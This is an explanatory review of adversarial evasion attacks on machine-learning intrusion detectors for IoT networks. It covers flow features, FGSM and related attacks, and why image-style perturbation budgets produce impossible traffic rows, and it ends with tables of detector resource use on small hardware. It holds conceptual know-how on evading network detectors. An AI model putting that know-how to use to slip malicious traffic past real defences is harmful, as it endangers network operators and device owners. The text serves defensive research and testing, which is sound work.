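# Adversarial testing of IoT intrusion detection and the poor fit of image-recognition methods

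## What does an IoT intrusion detector see, and what is an adversarial example?

A network intrusion detection system (a detector, for short) is software that watches network traffic and flags malicious activity. The Internet of Things (IoT) is the large and varied class of devices, such as thermostats, cameras, door locks and industrial sensors, that exchange data over a network. Detectors that guard these devices often use machine learning, in which a model learns from records of past traffic which patterns accompany attacks, so experts don't have to write every rule by hand. But small, calculated changes to a model's input can often make it give the wrong answer. Researchers studied this weakness most closely in image recognition and have since used the same methods to test intrusion detectors, although network traffic has to follow rules that don't apply to images.

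### From packets to flows

Devices send data in packets. Each packet has a header, which gives the sender's and receiver's addresses, the protocol, and usually the ports (numbers that identify which program on a machine the packet is for). Most packets also carry content. *Benchmarking Machine Learning Models for IoT Malware Detection under Data Scarcity* (Lyon, Saeedizade and Sengupta, 2026) describes the usual steps for classifying this traffic. A tool such as Wireshark or tcpdump records the packets in a capture file. The common kinds of model cannot use that file directly because they need a table with a fixed number of columns, so a flow exporter such as Zeek or CICFlowMeter groups the packets into flows and computes summary figures for each one.

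A flow is a summary of one exchange between two network endpoints. Its packets usually share the same source address, destination address, source port, destination port and protocol. *Dynamic Temporal Positional Encodings for Early Intrusion Detection in IoT* (2025) gives this as one of the most widely accepted definitions. When a packet arrives, the software checks whether it belongs to an open flow and, if not, starts a new one. Tools differ on when a flow ends. *Flow-Based Detection and Identification of Zero-Day IoT Cameras* (2025) describes how one tool, CICFlowMeter, does this. It starts a TCP flow at the packet that opens the connection and ends it at the packet that closes the connection. UDP has no such packets, so the tool uses elapsed time instead. By default, it cuts off any flow at 600 seconds. It writes each flow as one table row with 77 features, each in its own column.

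For example, a smart plug might report its power reading to a server over TCP. It sends six packets with 480 bytes of content and receives four packets with 160 bytes, all within two seconds. The exporter turns those ten packets into a single row: protocol TCP, duration 2 seconds, packets sent 6, packets received 4, bytes sent 480, bytes received 160, packets per second 5, mean bytes per packet 64. The row omits the packets' content and order.

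The choice of columns reflects what attacks tend to look like. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Raj, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 features and gives a reason for each group. Lopsided packet counts often point to scanning (probing a network for ways in) or flooding. Rates per second help catch denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a device with traffic. The time between packets differs when a program, rather than a person, is producing the traffic.

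The row depends on the exporter as well as on the traffic. Vitorino, Pinto and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Network Traffic Analysis*, ran the original capture files of three public IoT datasets through a different exporter, HERA. For the malware they selected from IoT-23, the published table held 31.4 million flows, while HERA produced 6.3 million from the same packets. For CICIoT23, a newer dataset, the count rose from 12.1 million to 72.8 million. On IoT-23, the F1 score of one model, a random forest, rose from 42% to 99%. (F1 falls when a model misses attacks or raises false alarms, and here it is averaged over the classes of traffic.) The devices and malware were the same in both cases, but not all of the gain comes from how the packets were grouped, since the new table also had four extra features and fewer gaps in the data.

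Flow tables are the most common input, but some detectors use others. *A-THENA* (2026) describes an IoT detector that reads the bytes of successive packets, without summary statistics. *Data-Efficient Unknown Attack Detection in IoT Networks Using Pretrained Language Models* (2026) combines flow-level and packet-level values into 60 columns.

### Preprocessing

A row such as the smart plug's mixes words, seconds and bytes, but the model needs numbers on comparable scales. Lyon and colleagues first delete the columns that only identify a connection, such as IP addresses, so that the model cannot learn which machine carried the infection. Two further steps matter for what follows.

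One-hot encoding replaces a column of category names with one column per category, and puts a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others. With three protocols, TCP becomes (1, 0, 0), UDP becomes (0, 1, 0) and ICMP, which carries control messages such as pings, becomes (0, 0, 1).

Min-max scaling deals with quantities. It maps the smallest value in the training data to 0 and the largest to 1:

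scaled value = (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

With some made-up ranges, the smart plug's row changes as follows.

| Feature | Raw value | Range in the training data | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol | TCP | TCP, UDP or ICMP | 1, 0, 0 |
| Duration | 2 seconds | 0 to 100 seconds | 0.02 |
| Packets sent | 6 | 1 to 501 | 0.01 |
| Bytes sent | 480 | 0 to 48,000 | 0.01 |

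On these ranges, adding 0.01 to a scaled value means adding one second of duration, five packets or 480 bytes, depending on the column.

Both steps are common in IoT work. The survey *Feature-Oriented IoT Malware Analysis* (2025) describes several detectors that use min-max scaling, some of which also use one-hot encoding. Raj and colleagues instead use label encoding, which gives each protocol a whole number in a single column, and scale quantities by how many standard deviations they lie from the mean.

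### The classifier and the alert

*Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ennaji, De Gaspari and colleagues, 2024) compares the two types of older detector. Signature detection looks for patterns that experts have extracted from earlier attacks. It raises few false alarms but misses uncatalogued attacks. Anomaly detection models normal behaviour and reports departures from it. It can catch a new attack if the attack visibly changes behaviour, but it raises more false alarms. Many machine-learning detectors in IoT research fit neither type neatly. They train on rows labelled benign or malicious, then generalise from the known attacks to similar ones.

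Most of these detectors use one of two families of model. The first is tree ensembles. A decision tree puts a row through a series of threshold tests, such as whether the scaled duration is below 0.3 or whether the TCP column is 1, until it reaches a label. A random forest trains many trees on random portions of the data and combines their votes. Gradient boosting, which XGBoost and LightGBM implement, adds trees one after another, each fitted to reduce the error left by the earlier ones.

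The other family is neural networks. A network multiplies the inputs by weights, adds up the results, passes them through simple non-linear functions and repeats this over several layers to produce a score for each label. The score changes slightly when an input changes slightly, so an attacker can compute its gradient, which lists how fast the score changes with each input. A tree's output stays the same until some feature crosses a threshold and then jumps, so the attacker has no useful gradient to follow.

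On unaltered traffic, both families do well. Lyon and colleagues sampled 25 million flows from IoT-23 and used four models to separate benign flows from malicious ones. Random forest and LightGBM reached F1 scores of 0.998, a small neural network 0.996, and logistic regression, a much simpler model, 0.980. Telling malware families apart was harder, with the random forest scoring 0.977 and logistic regression 0.657. These scores are far higher than the 42% that Vitorino and colleagues measured for a random forest on published IoT-23 flows, but the two teams chose different subsets of the attacks, and Lyon's team kept columns, such as connection state, that the other team left out.

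Finally, the detector sends an alert if the model labels a row malicious or gives it a score that passes the operator's threshold.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model misclassify it. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, traces the idea to work on spam filters in 2004 and earlier. In 2013 two groups, one under Christian Szegedy and one under Battista Biggio, independently found that they could use gradients to construct such inputs efficiently. Szegedy's group worked on image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial example".

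What made the image results striking was the size of the change, often too small for a person to notice. The usual statement of the aim has this built in. In the notation of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, x is the original image, δ the change, C the classifier, t the wrong label that the attacker wants, and D a measure of distance. The attacker looks for the δ that will

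minimise D(x, x + δ), such that C(x + δ) = t and every pixel of x + δ lies between 0 and 1.

The last condition keeps brightness between black and white, so the result is still an image. An attack is targeted if the attacker chooses the label t, and untargeted if any wrong label counts as success.

Three measures of distance are standard. L0 counts how many inputs changed. L2 is ordinary straight-line distance. L∞ is the largest change to any single input. If an attack changes three inputs by 0.03, 0 and 0.04, the L0 distance is 2, the L2 distance is 0.05 and the L∞ distance is 0.04. Researchers often fix the largest distance they will allow and look for the most damaging change within it. This limit is called the perturbation budget, usually written ε. Image researchers use it in place of a human viewer's judgement, assuming that a picture still looks the same if no pixel changes by more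 than ε. Carlini and Wagner, who used all three measures, noted that none matches human perception perfectly.

### The fast gradient sign method

The textbook attack comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) produces the altered input x′ in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here y is the correct label, θ stands for the model's weights, and J is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓ J, gives the direction in which a small change to each input value would increase the loss, and how strongly. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, so each input value with a non-zero gradient moves up or down by exactly ε.

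Suppose three pixels have the values 0.20, 0.50 and 0.90, the gradient is (0.8, −0.1, 0.02) and ε is 0.05. The signs are +1, −1 and +1, so the new values are 0.25, 0.45 and 0.95. If a value leaves the permitted range, the attacker clips it to the nearest limit, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains. The targeted version computes the loss for the label t that the attacker wants, and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

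Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such a crude step works because neural networks behave in a largely linear way, and small changes add up in a linear model. If the model has n inputs and its weights have average size m, moving each input by ε in the worst direction shifts the output by ε·m·n. With m at 0.1, moving each input by only 0.01 shifts the output by 0.1 in a model with 100 inputs and by 100 in a model with 100,000 inputs.

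Their best-known example is a photograph of a panda. With ε at 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record, the classifier GoogLeNet labeled the altered photograph a gibbon. On handwritten digits they used a much larger ε, 0.25, which left the digits readable to people, and one type of neural network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images.

### The other generic attacks

Later methods keep the same aim and change the search.

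- Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard strong test, takes many small FGSM-like steps and after each one moves the input back inside the budget if it has strayed out.
- The Carlini–Wagner attack sets no budget in advance and searches for the smallest change that works, by minimising the distance plus a penalty that lasts until the model gives the wanted label.
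- The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), from *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), changes as few inputs as it can, picking at each step those that do most to push the model towards the wanted label.
- Query-based attacks need no gradient from inside the model, and steer by the scores or labels that it returns for a series of trial inputs.

Researchers designed these generic attacks for image classifiers and included no rules of network traffic. The attacks work on any list of numbers, so they can be applied to a detector with almost no adaptation. The preprocessed row serves as the image, and "malicious" serves as the correct label. Raj and colleagues ran FGSM and PGD against IoT detectors this way in 2026, with budgets from 0.01 to 0.1 on the scaled features.

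### What the attacker knows

All the attacks above are evasion attacks, in which the attacker alters the input to a trained model. Poisoning attacks corrupt the training data instead. Evasion succeeds when the detector labels a malicious record benign, and the evasion rate is the share of malicious records mislabeled this way.

Attacks also differ in how much access they assume. In a white-box attack, the attacker can see inside the model, including its weights. FGSM, PGD, Carlini–Wagner and JSMA all need this access in their basic form because they compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees at most the model's outputs. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical, but says white-box attacks are worth studying to learn how a system holds up against the worst case. Gray-box attacks cover a range of assumptions between the two. NIST singles out one case as important for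 cybersecurity, in which the attacker knows which features the system extracts and has similar data, but doesn't know the model.

A black-box attacker can find adversarial examples by querying the target model. According to NIST, recent query-based methods against classifiers in general typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Alternatively, the attacker can train a substitute model, make adversarial examples against it with full white-box access, and present them to the target. This method, called transfer, often works because different models trained for the same task tend to have similar boundaries between classes. It also avoids the need for a gradient from the target, which tree ensembles lack. To attack a random forest, Raj and colleagues generated the examples on a neural network.

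### Adversarial training

The most prominent defence is adversarial training, which means training a model on correctly labelled adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the first practical version in 2014. They weighted ordinary digits and FGSM versions of the same digits equally during training, and kept regenerating the FGSM versions as the model changed. The model's error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks trained on digits with random noise of the same size still got between 86% and 90% of the FGSM examples wrong, so the benefit came from training on the worst-case direction.

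Mądry and colleagues put the idea into a general form in 2017:

find the weights θ that minimise the average, over the training data, of max L(θ, x + δ, y), where δ ranges over a set S of allowed changes

L is again the loss. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed change that raises the loss most. The outer part is the defence, which adjusts the weights so that even this change does little harm. Using PGD for the inner part, they trained a digit classifier that kept more than 89% accuracy under the strongest attacks they tried. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, accuracy was only 46%.

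In 2025 NIST still listed adversarial training among the most promising defences against evasion, but warned that it tends to lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. It also noted that many other defences had looked sound until someone tried a stronger attack. Adversarial training protects against the changes in S, a set the researcher has to choose before training begins. For images, Mądry and colleagues wanted S to capture what looks alike to a person, so they included every change that alters no pixel by more than ε.

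## Which assumptions of image attacks fail on network traffic?

An attack that changes every pixel by up to ε relies on several assumptions that can each fail on a table of network flows. In images, each pixel can change independently, brightness varies almost continuously, and a step of a given size means the same thing in every part of the picture. People can't see a small enough step. The classifier is usually a neural network, so the attack can follow its gradient. The altered numbers still form a picture, which the attacker can save and submit.

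### A worked example

In an invented example, a TCP flow lasts 2 seconds and carries 5,000 bytes, or 2,500 bytes per second. The shortest gap between two packets is 0.1 seconds and the longest is 0.4 seconds. The scaling ranges all start at zero and end at 10 seconds for duration, 50,000 for bytes, 25,000 for bytes per second and 1 second for each gap. An attacker applies FGSM with ε = 0.2. The table shows one possible set of gradient signs.

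| Feature | Original | Scaled | Step | Scaled after step | In ordinary units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP column | 1 | 1.0 | −0.2 | 0.8 | none |
| UDP column | 0 | 0.0 | +0.2 | 0.2 | none |
| ICMP column | 0 | 0.0 | +0.2 | 0.2 | none |
| Duration | 2 s | 0.2 | +0.2 | 0.4 | 4 s |
| Bytes | 5,000 | 0.1 | +0.2 | 0.3 | 15,000 |
| Bytes per second | 2,500 | 0.1 | +0.2 | 0.3 | 7,500 |
| Shortest gap | 0.1 s | 0.1 | +0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 s |
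| Longest gap | 0.4 s | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 s |

All the new values lie between 0 and 1, so clipping, the only check in the image version of the attack, does not change them. But no network could produce this row. It describes a flow that is partly TCP, partly UDP and partly ICMP. The rate column holds 7,500 bytes per second, although 15,000 bytes in 4 seconds is 3,750 bytes per second, and the minimum gap is larger than the maximum.

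A smaller step shrinks these errors but does not eliminate them. With ε at 0.1, the gaps become 0.2 and 0.3 seconds, which are in the right order, but the protocol columns hold 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, and the rate column holds 5,000 when 10,000 bytes in 3 seconds gives 3,333. Even at 0.01, the smallest budget that Raj and colleagues used, the rate column holds 2,750, while the byte and duration columns give 2,619.

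The example shows only that the row is impossible. A detector might label it benign or flag it, but either result is for a row the detector will never receive in use. Such rows are common in published tests. *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (Grini, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) found that up to 80.3% of the examples from generic attacks broke traffic rules.

### Features that move together

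*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) singles out images as a domain where the attacker can modify any pixel independently. A flow exporter, by contrast, computes all its columns from the same packets, so changing the traffic usually changes several columns at once.

Some of the links are arithmetic, such as the one between bytes, duration and rate. Others come from the protocols. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020) treats the protocol as a "primary feature", meaning that its value limits what other columns may hold. TCP flags, the markers that open, close and manage a connection, belong only to TCP flows, so a UDP row must have zeros in those columns. The limits can also form a chain. In an example from the same paper, the encryption protocol SSL implies TCP, which restricts further columns. Grini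 and colleagues write such rules as implications. If a flow is TCP, its service must come from a list that includes remote login and email; if it is UDP, the list includes time synchronisation and network management.

Links between quantities are easier to overlook. elShehaby and Matrawy (2023), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, a paper they revised in March 2026, point out that an attacker cannot lengthen a flow while shortening the gaps between packets in both directions. (Strictly, the attacker could do so by sending more packets, but then the packet counts would have to change too.)

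The attacker also controls only some of the columns in a row. A flow summarises both sides of an exchange, and the other side determines the number, size and timing of the packets it returns. In the smart plug's flow from the previous section, the server sent the four packets and 160 bytes that came back. FGSM would alter those columns as freely as the ones the attacker controls.

*Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) therefore sorts features by how much control the attacker has over them. The attacker directly controls some features, such as the sender's packet and byte totals, can influence some aggregate statistics by repeating behaviour over many flows, and has no control over features that the remote host or the network determines. This division is a little too clean, since a server that receives more requests will normally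 send more replies. The attacker can therefore change the returned traffic but can't set it to a chosen value.

### Values that cannot move a little

Image attacks can treat pixels as continuous even though an ordinary 8-bit image has only 256 levels of brightness per colour. The levels are so close together that rounding to the nearest one barely disturbs an attack. Rounding can disturb an attack much more in a protocol column, which has only two possible values.

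Alatwi and Morisset (2021) report in *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain* that FGSM adds 0.1 to a binary feature, which can only be left unchanged or flipped. Because FGSM perturbs every column, it also switches on several categories of the same feature at once. They found the same flaws in Carlini–Wagner, JSMA and two other generic attacks.

If an attack changes each protocol column by less than 0.5, rounding the columns afterwards restores their original values and removes any part of the model's error that depended on the fractional values. A real change from TCP to UDP requires one column to fall by 1 and another to rise by 1. This is an L∞ distance of 1, ten times the largest budget in Raj and colleagues' tests. With a budget of 0.1, an attack can therefore alter the protocol columns only by creating impossible mixtures of protocols.

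Counts have a milder version of the same problem. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) tests detectors by shifting each malicious row part of the way towards the average benign row, and notes that a naive shift can produce fractional packet counts. Rounding makes sense for counts, but it affects other features. If 6.4 packets become 6, the mean packet size has to change as well.

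Label encoding doesn't avoid the problem. If TCP is 0, UDP is 1 and ICMP is 2, an attack that increases the number moves from TCP through UDP to ICMP, an order that has no meaning on a network. If the encoding uses the official protocol numbers, an attack could also produce a number that matches no protocol, since elShehaby and Matrawy note that some numbers are unassigned.

### One budget, many meanings

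In the worked example, a step of 0.2 meant 2 seconds of duration, 10,000 bytes, 5,000 bytes per second or 0.2 seconds between packets, depending on the feature. In an image, a step of a given size always means the same change, because every column holds brightness on the same scale. When traffic features are min-max scaled, the size of a step in real units depends on the extremes in the training data, which may be accidents of what the researchers recorded.

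Suppose one 600-second flow is added to the training data. The duration range grows from 10 seconds to 600, so the same step of 0.2 now means two minutes instead of two seconds, even though the attack and the test traffic are unchanged. Two papers that report results "at ε = 0.1" may therefore have allowed very different changes, even on the same columns.

The same change can also be large for one flow and small for another. Adding 10,000 bytes triples the size of the invented flow but increases a 40,000-byte flow by only a quarter.

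The L0 distance, which counts changed columns, can be small even when the change is important. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, a review of 53 papers, give the example of a loan application in which "employed" becomes "unemployed". Only one column has changed, but a lender would be right to reach a different decision. The count also depends on how the data is encoded. Changing TCP to UDP counts as two changes with one-hot encoding and one with label encoding.

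Researchers can weight each column, for instance by how hard it is for an attacker to modify, as one variant of Carlini–Wagner in that review does. Choosing the weights requires knowledge of the network, which an ε chosen for photographs does not reflect.

### Small does not mean harmless to the attack

In image attacks, the perturbation budget hides the change from a viewer and keeps the label correct, since a panda with slightly altered pixels is still a panda. Grini and colleagues call human imperceptibility irrelevant to IoT network data because people don't perceive the data. The loss of the label guarantee is more serious, because whether a malicious flow is still malicious depends on what its packets do when they arrive, and the distance between two rows of data is a poor guide to that.

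*SoK* (Vitorino, Praça and Maia, 2023), a survey of realistic attacks and defences, uses Slowloris as an example. Slowloris is a denial-of-service attack that ties up a web server by holding many connections open for as long as possible. In the example, the gaps between packets range from 20 to 30 seconds, and the server closes any connection that has been silent for 30 seconds. The survey compares three altered versions of the attack.

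| Shortest gap | Longest gap | Largest change to either column | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 s | 28 s | 2 s | Still a working attack |
| 18 s | 32 s | 2 s | Harmless, because the server closes the connection first |
| 26 s | 24 s | 6 s | Impossible |

The working version and the harmless one both change each column by 2 seconds. They are therefore equally far from the original under L0, L2 or L∞, however the columns are scaled, so any budget that allows one also allows the other.

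Large changes can also be compatible with an attack. A traffic flood that lasts an hour has very different feature values from one that lasts a minute, but it is still a flood. Pierazzi and colleagues, who built their own attack on real Android apps, concluded that a maximum change in feature values matters less when the attacker is altering real objects. On network traffic, a fixed budget can therefore allow rows that nobody could send and exclude some that an attacker could.

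Attackers must still conceal their changes, but in other ways. Pierazzi and colleagues require an altered object to look plausible to a person who inspects it. *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (2025) adds that any delay the attacker introduces must go unnoticed, since detectors often analyse traffic in real time. Researchers have rarely studied plausibility. Judging by titles and abstracts, Dyrmishi and colleagues found that only one of their 53 papers explicitly examined it, while 23 examined whether attackers could realistically produce the adversarial examples.

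### Missing gradients and silent detectors

Many intrusion detectors are tree ensembles, which have no useful gradient. The 2023 survey by Vitorino and colleagues lists 26 evasion methods that researchers have used against detectors. Nine need full access to a model's gradients, so in their basic form they cannot attack a random forest. The survey rates only five of the 26 as potentially able to respect a network's constraints.

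This is the easiest of the failed assumptions to work around, because the attacker can query the detector or transfer examples from a substitute model. But both workarounds require further assumptions. An online image classifier typically returns its answer to whoever submits a picture, whereas a detector sends its alerts to the network's operators. elShehaby and Matrawy ask how an outsider could query a detector at all, and Vitorino and colleagues expect the attacker to learn that an example got past the detector only if the whole cyber-attack succeeds. Repeated queries may also set off the alerts the attacker wants to avoid.

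Transfer attacks avoid querying the detector but require the attacker to know roughly what it measures. An attacker knows that an image classifier takes pixels as input, but may not know which exporter a detector uses, which columns it keeps or how it scales them. elShehaby and Matrawy argue that a study that gives the attacker this information should not call the attack black-box.

Of the 61 papers that Alatwi and Morisset reviewed in 2021, 60% gave the attacker complete knowledge of the detector. Alatwi and Morisset considered such access infeasible in practice but still thought the tests useful to designers. That seems right, and it makes this problem different from the others. A white-box test on a neural detector can be a legitimate worst case, provided that the rows it uses could exist, since even an attacker who knows the model can't produce impossible ones.

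### From a row back to packets

The last assumption is that the attacker can turn the altered input into a real object. Pierazzi and colleagues state the problem in general terms. Let Z be the problem space, which here contains sequences of packets, and let X be the feature space, which contains rows of numbers. A feature mapping φ takes each packet sequence z to its row:

x = φ(z)

For a flow-based detector, φ is the exporter followed by the preprocessing. A feature-space attack adds a change δ to the row x and gives x + δ to the model. A problem-space attack applies a transformation T to the packets z, so the model receives φ(T(z)). To carry out a feature-space attack on a real network, the attacker must therefore find packets z′ such that φ(z′) = x + δ.

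Turning altered features back into an input is nearly trivial with images, because the pixels are the features and the attacker can save the altered array as a new file. With flows, φ has no inverse for two reasons. Many packet sequences give the same row, because the exporter discards the packets' contents and order. That alone wouldn't stop an attacker, who needs only one suitable sequence. The greater obstacle is that many rows, including the one in the worked example, correspond to no packet sequence.

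φ is also not differentiable. An exporter counts whole packets and splits flows at a time limit, so a slight change in the traffic may leave a column unchanged or make it jump. The attacker therefore can't use the chain rule to carry the model's gradient back through φ and learn how to change the packets, and has to search by trial or approximation instead.

Real changes also have by-products. If the packets in a flow get larger, total bytes rise, and so do mean packet size and bytes per second. Pierazzi and colleagues call the unplanned part "side-effect features" and write it as η, so the model actually receives

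φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

The side effects don't follow the gradient. They may help the attack or ruin it, and the attacker generally can't calculate them in advance.

A common compromise is to stay in the feature space but restrict the search to rows that obey written rules. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, write Ω for the set of constraints and define the feasible set as

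X_Ω = {x in X such that x satisfies every constraint in Ω}

The attacker then looks for the nearest row that lies in X_Ω and gets the wanted label. This differs from Carlini and Wagner's statement of the problem only in requiring the row to lie in X_Ω instead of requiring every value to lie between 0 and 1. There are several kinds of constraints.

| Kind of constraint | Example in a flow table |
|---|---|
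| Fixed features | The attacker cannot set the number of packets that the server returns |
| Data type | Packet counts are whole numbers, and flags that record yes or no are 0 or 1 |
| Range | Durations and byte counts are never negative |
| Single category | Exactly one protocol column holds a 1 |
| Arithmetic | Bytes per second × duration = bytes |
| Order | The shortest gap does not exceed the longest |
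| Protocol rules | Only TCP flows have TCP flags |

The attack works on scaled values, so the arithmetic rule has to use them too. Let b, r and d be the scaled bytes, rate and duration. With the ranges in the worked example, the rule becomes 50,000b = 25,000r × 10d, or b = 5rd. The original row satisfies this, since 5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.1. After the step, 5rd is 5 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.6 but b is 0.3, so the row breaks the rule. Because the rule multiplies two features together, an attack that handles only linear constraints cannot enforce it exactly.

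Pierazzi and colleagues proved that a successful feature-space attack within Ω is necessary for a real (problem-space) attack, but it isn't sufficient. To guarantee a real attack, the attacker must also be able to produce every change that Ω allows, exactly and without side effects. Images come close to meeting that condition, but flow tables generally don't.

The theorem does make feature-space tests useful, because if no row in the feasible set fools the detector, no real attack of that type can. But this holds only if Ω includes everything the attacker could do and the search was thorough enough to find any row that works. A failed FGSM run proves very little, and a fixed ε may exclude the very changes an attacker would make.

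Of the 19 gradient-based attacks on tabular data that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed in 2025, 13 were adapted from image attacks, mostly by adding a penalty for breaking constraints or a step that moves the row back into the feasible set. The reviewers inferred that small changes to existing attacks might be enough in many situations, though they expected categorical features and complicated relations between features to need more specialised methods. This is plausible for rules that someone can write down, but it doesn't help with rules that nobody thought to include.

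### Valid, coherent and realisable

Researchers use words such as "realistic" and "feasible" for several different properties of an adversarial example. Three tests keep them apart.

- An example is **valid** if it satisfies the traffic rules that a study checks.
- It is **coherent** if it can still do what its class of cyber-attack is meant to do.
- It is **realisable** if the attacker could send some sequence of packets that produces it.

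The first two terms come from Vitorino and colleagues. Validity means complying with the structure of the domain, and coherence means complying with the characteristics of a particular class. Realisability adds the question about the mapping φ.

An adversarial example can be valid without being coherent. *Towards Adversarial Realism and Robust Learning for IoT Intrusion Detection and Classification* (Vitorino, Praça and Maia, 2023) describes a short denial-of-service attack that overloads a server with rapid requests. Suppose an adversarial change increases the shortest gap between packets but keeps it below the longest gap. A network could still carry this traffic, but if the requests now arrive too slowly to overload the server, the flow is no longer a denial-of-service attack. A detector would then be right to label it benign, but a study that checks only validity would count that label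 as a successful evasion.

To prevent this, they add a rule for each class. For short denial-of-service flows, the shortest gap may not exceed the highest value on record. This is a sensible stand-in for testing whether a new attack works, but it only checks that the attack resembles past ones. A stronger server could withstand a flow within the recorded range, and a flow with longer gaps could still succeed against a weak device.

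Judging which features an attack depends on is also error-prone. IDSGAN, an early method from Lin and colleagues, uses a neural network to generate adversarial traffic records. It was designed to leave each attack's functional features unchanged, but Alatwi and Morisset report that it altered two of them.

A row can pass both checks and still be unrealisable. Suppose the invented flow, after a step of 0.1, is repaired by rounding the protocol columns and recalculating the rate. The result is a TCP flow of 3 seconds and 10,000 bytes, with gaps of 0.2 to 0.3 seconds between packets. It satisfies every rule mentioned so far, and if its values also fall within the recorded ranges for its class of attack, it passes a coherence check. But if the row also has a packet count of 10, which the attack left unchanged, no sequence of packets can produce it. Ten packets have nine gaps, and nine gaps of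 at most 0.3 seconds add up to at most 2.7 seconds, which is less than the flow's duration. A study would catch the error only if someone had written a rule connecting duration, packet count and longest gap.

Real checks have omissions like this. The filter that Grini and colleagues published for TCP flows checks the binary columns, the protocol, the service and the flag, but it has no rule relating one quantity to another, such as bytes to duration. Rules derived partly from a dataset may also be too strict, rejecting traffic that a network could carry but that the dataset doesn't contain. Whether traffic counts as valid therefore depends on which rules are used to check it.

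Starting from packets guarantees that a row is realisable, provided the attacker could send those packets, but it doesn't guarantee coherence. elShehaby and Matrawy note that a receiver discards packets with faulty headers, and that altering a packet's contents may remove the part that did the damage. They add that existing problem-space attacks on detectors haven't been tested to see whether the altered traffic is still harmful. For example, anyone could send the slow flood described above, but it would do nothing.

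Some recent papers state which of these properties they tested. Nassiri et al. (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, changed scaled features of IoT botnet traffic without enforcing any protocol rules, so they describe the results as weaknesses of the model and not as traffic that an attacker could necessarily send. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* does more to keep its rows valid. It changes only features that it treats as under the attacker's control and recalculates the totals that depend on them, but it does not claim that editing a real packet trace could produce every row.

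## What do IoT devices, networks and datasets change?

Most of the traffic rules in the previous section apply to an office laptop as much as to a thermostat. For example, a flow on either device has one protocol, and its rate equals its bytes divided by its duration. IoT differs in that its hardware is weak, its devices each serve a single purpose, some of its protocols are its own, and very different devices share a network. Each difference could help the attacker or the defender. Researchers have measured the resources detectors use on small hardware, but most claims about the other differences rest on argument rather than measurement.

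### Where the detector runs

Many designs put the intrusion detector on a gateway, the box through which IoT devices reach the internet, because the devices are hard to protect individually. A light bulb or a sensor has little memory, processing power or energy to spare for security software, and IoT devices vary so much in operating system and function that one program can hardly protect them all. A gateway sees the traffic of every device behind it, and malware that takes over one device can't simply switch the detector off. Internet engineers once presumed that a device could best protect itself. Lear, Droms and Romascanu (2019), in *Manufacturer Usage Description Specification*, accept this for laptops and phones but treat special-purpose devices differently.

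Nawasra and Abualkibash (2026), in *A Deployment-Aware Feasibility Framework for Machine Learning-Based IoT Intrusion Detection*, recommend simple statistical models for devices, tree ensembles for gateways and deep neural networks for the cloud. They rate each model from 1 to 5 on computation, memory and latency, then take a weighted average for each location, with a lower average meaning a better fit. They assigned these ratings for illustration and did not measure them. The ratings also do little to support the recommendation. A random forest gets 3 for computation, memory and latency, so its average is 3.0 in all three locations. The deep network they rate averages 4.25 in the cloud, which counts as "low feasibility" on their scale.

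Measurements of resource use are more informative. *A-THENA* compares models on a Raspberry Pi Zero 2 W, a small single-board computer. *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection* (2026) reports the resource use of a neural network on a Siemens industrial gateway and a Raspberry Pi 5. *CITADEL* (2026) uses a less powerful device, the ESP32-C6 microcontroller for sensor nodes, but its model detects radio jamming from signal measurements rather than flows.

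| Hardware and its memory | Model | Time per classification | Memory used | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESP32-C6, about 416 KiB | *CITADEL*, 1,362 parameters | about 9.5 ms | not given here | not given here |
| Raspberry Pi Zero 2 W, 512 MB | Random forest | 25.2 ms, plus 664 ms to compute features | 20.3 MB | not given here |
| Raspberry Pi Zero 2 W, 512 MB | XGBoost | 3.7 ms, plus 664 ms to compute features | 17.7 MB | not given here |
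| Raspberry Pi Zero 2 W, 512 MB | *A-THENA*'s network, on raw packets | 1.4 ms | 3.3 MB | not given here |
| Siemens IoT2050 gateway, 2 GB | Neural network in 8-bit arithmetic | 2.9 ms | 31 MB | 3.5 mJ |
| Raspberry Pi 5, 8 GB | The same network | 0.6 ms | 28 MB | 1.3 mJ |

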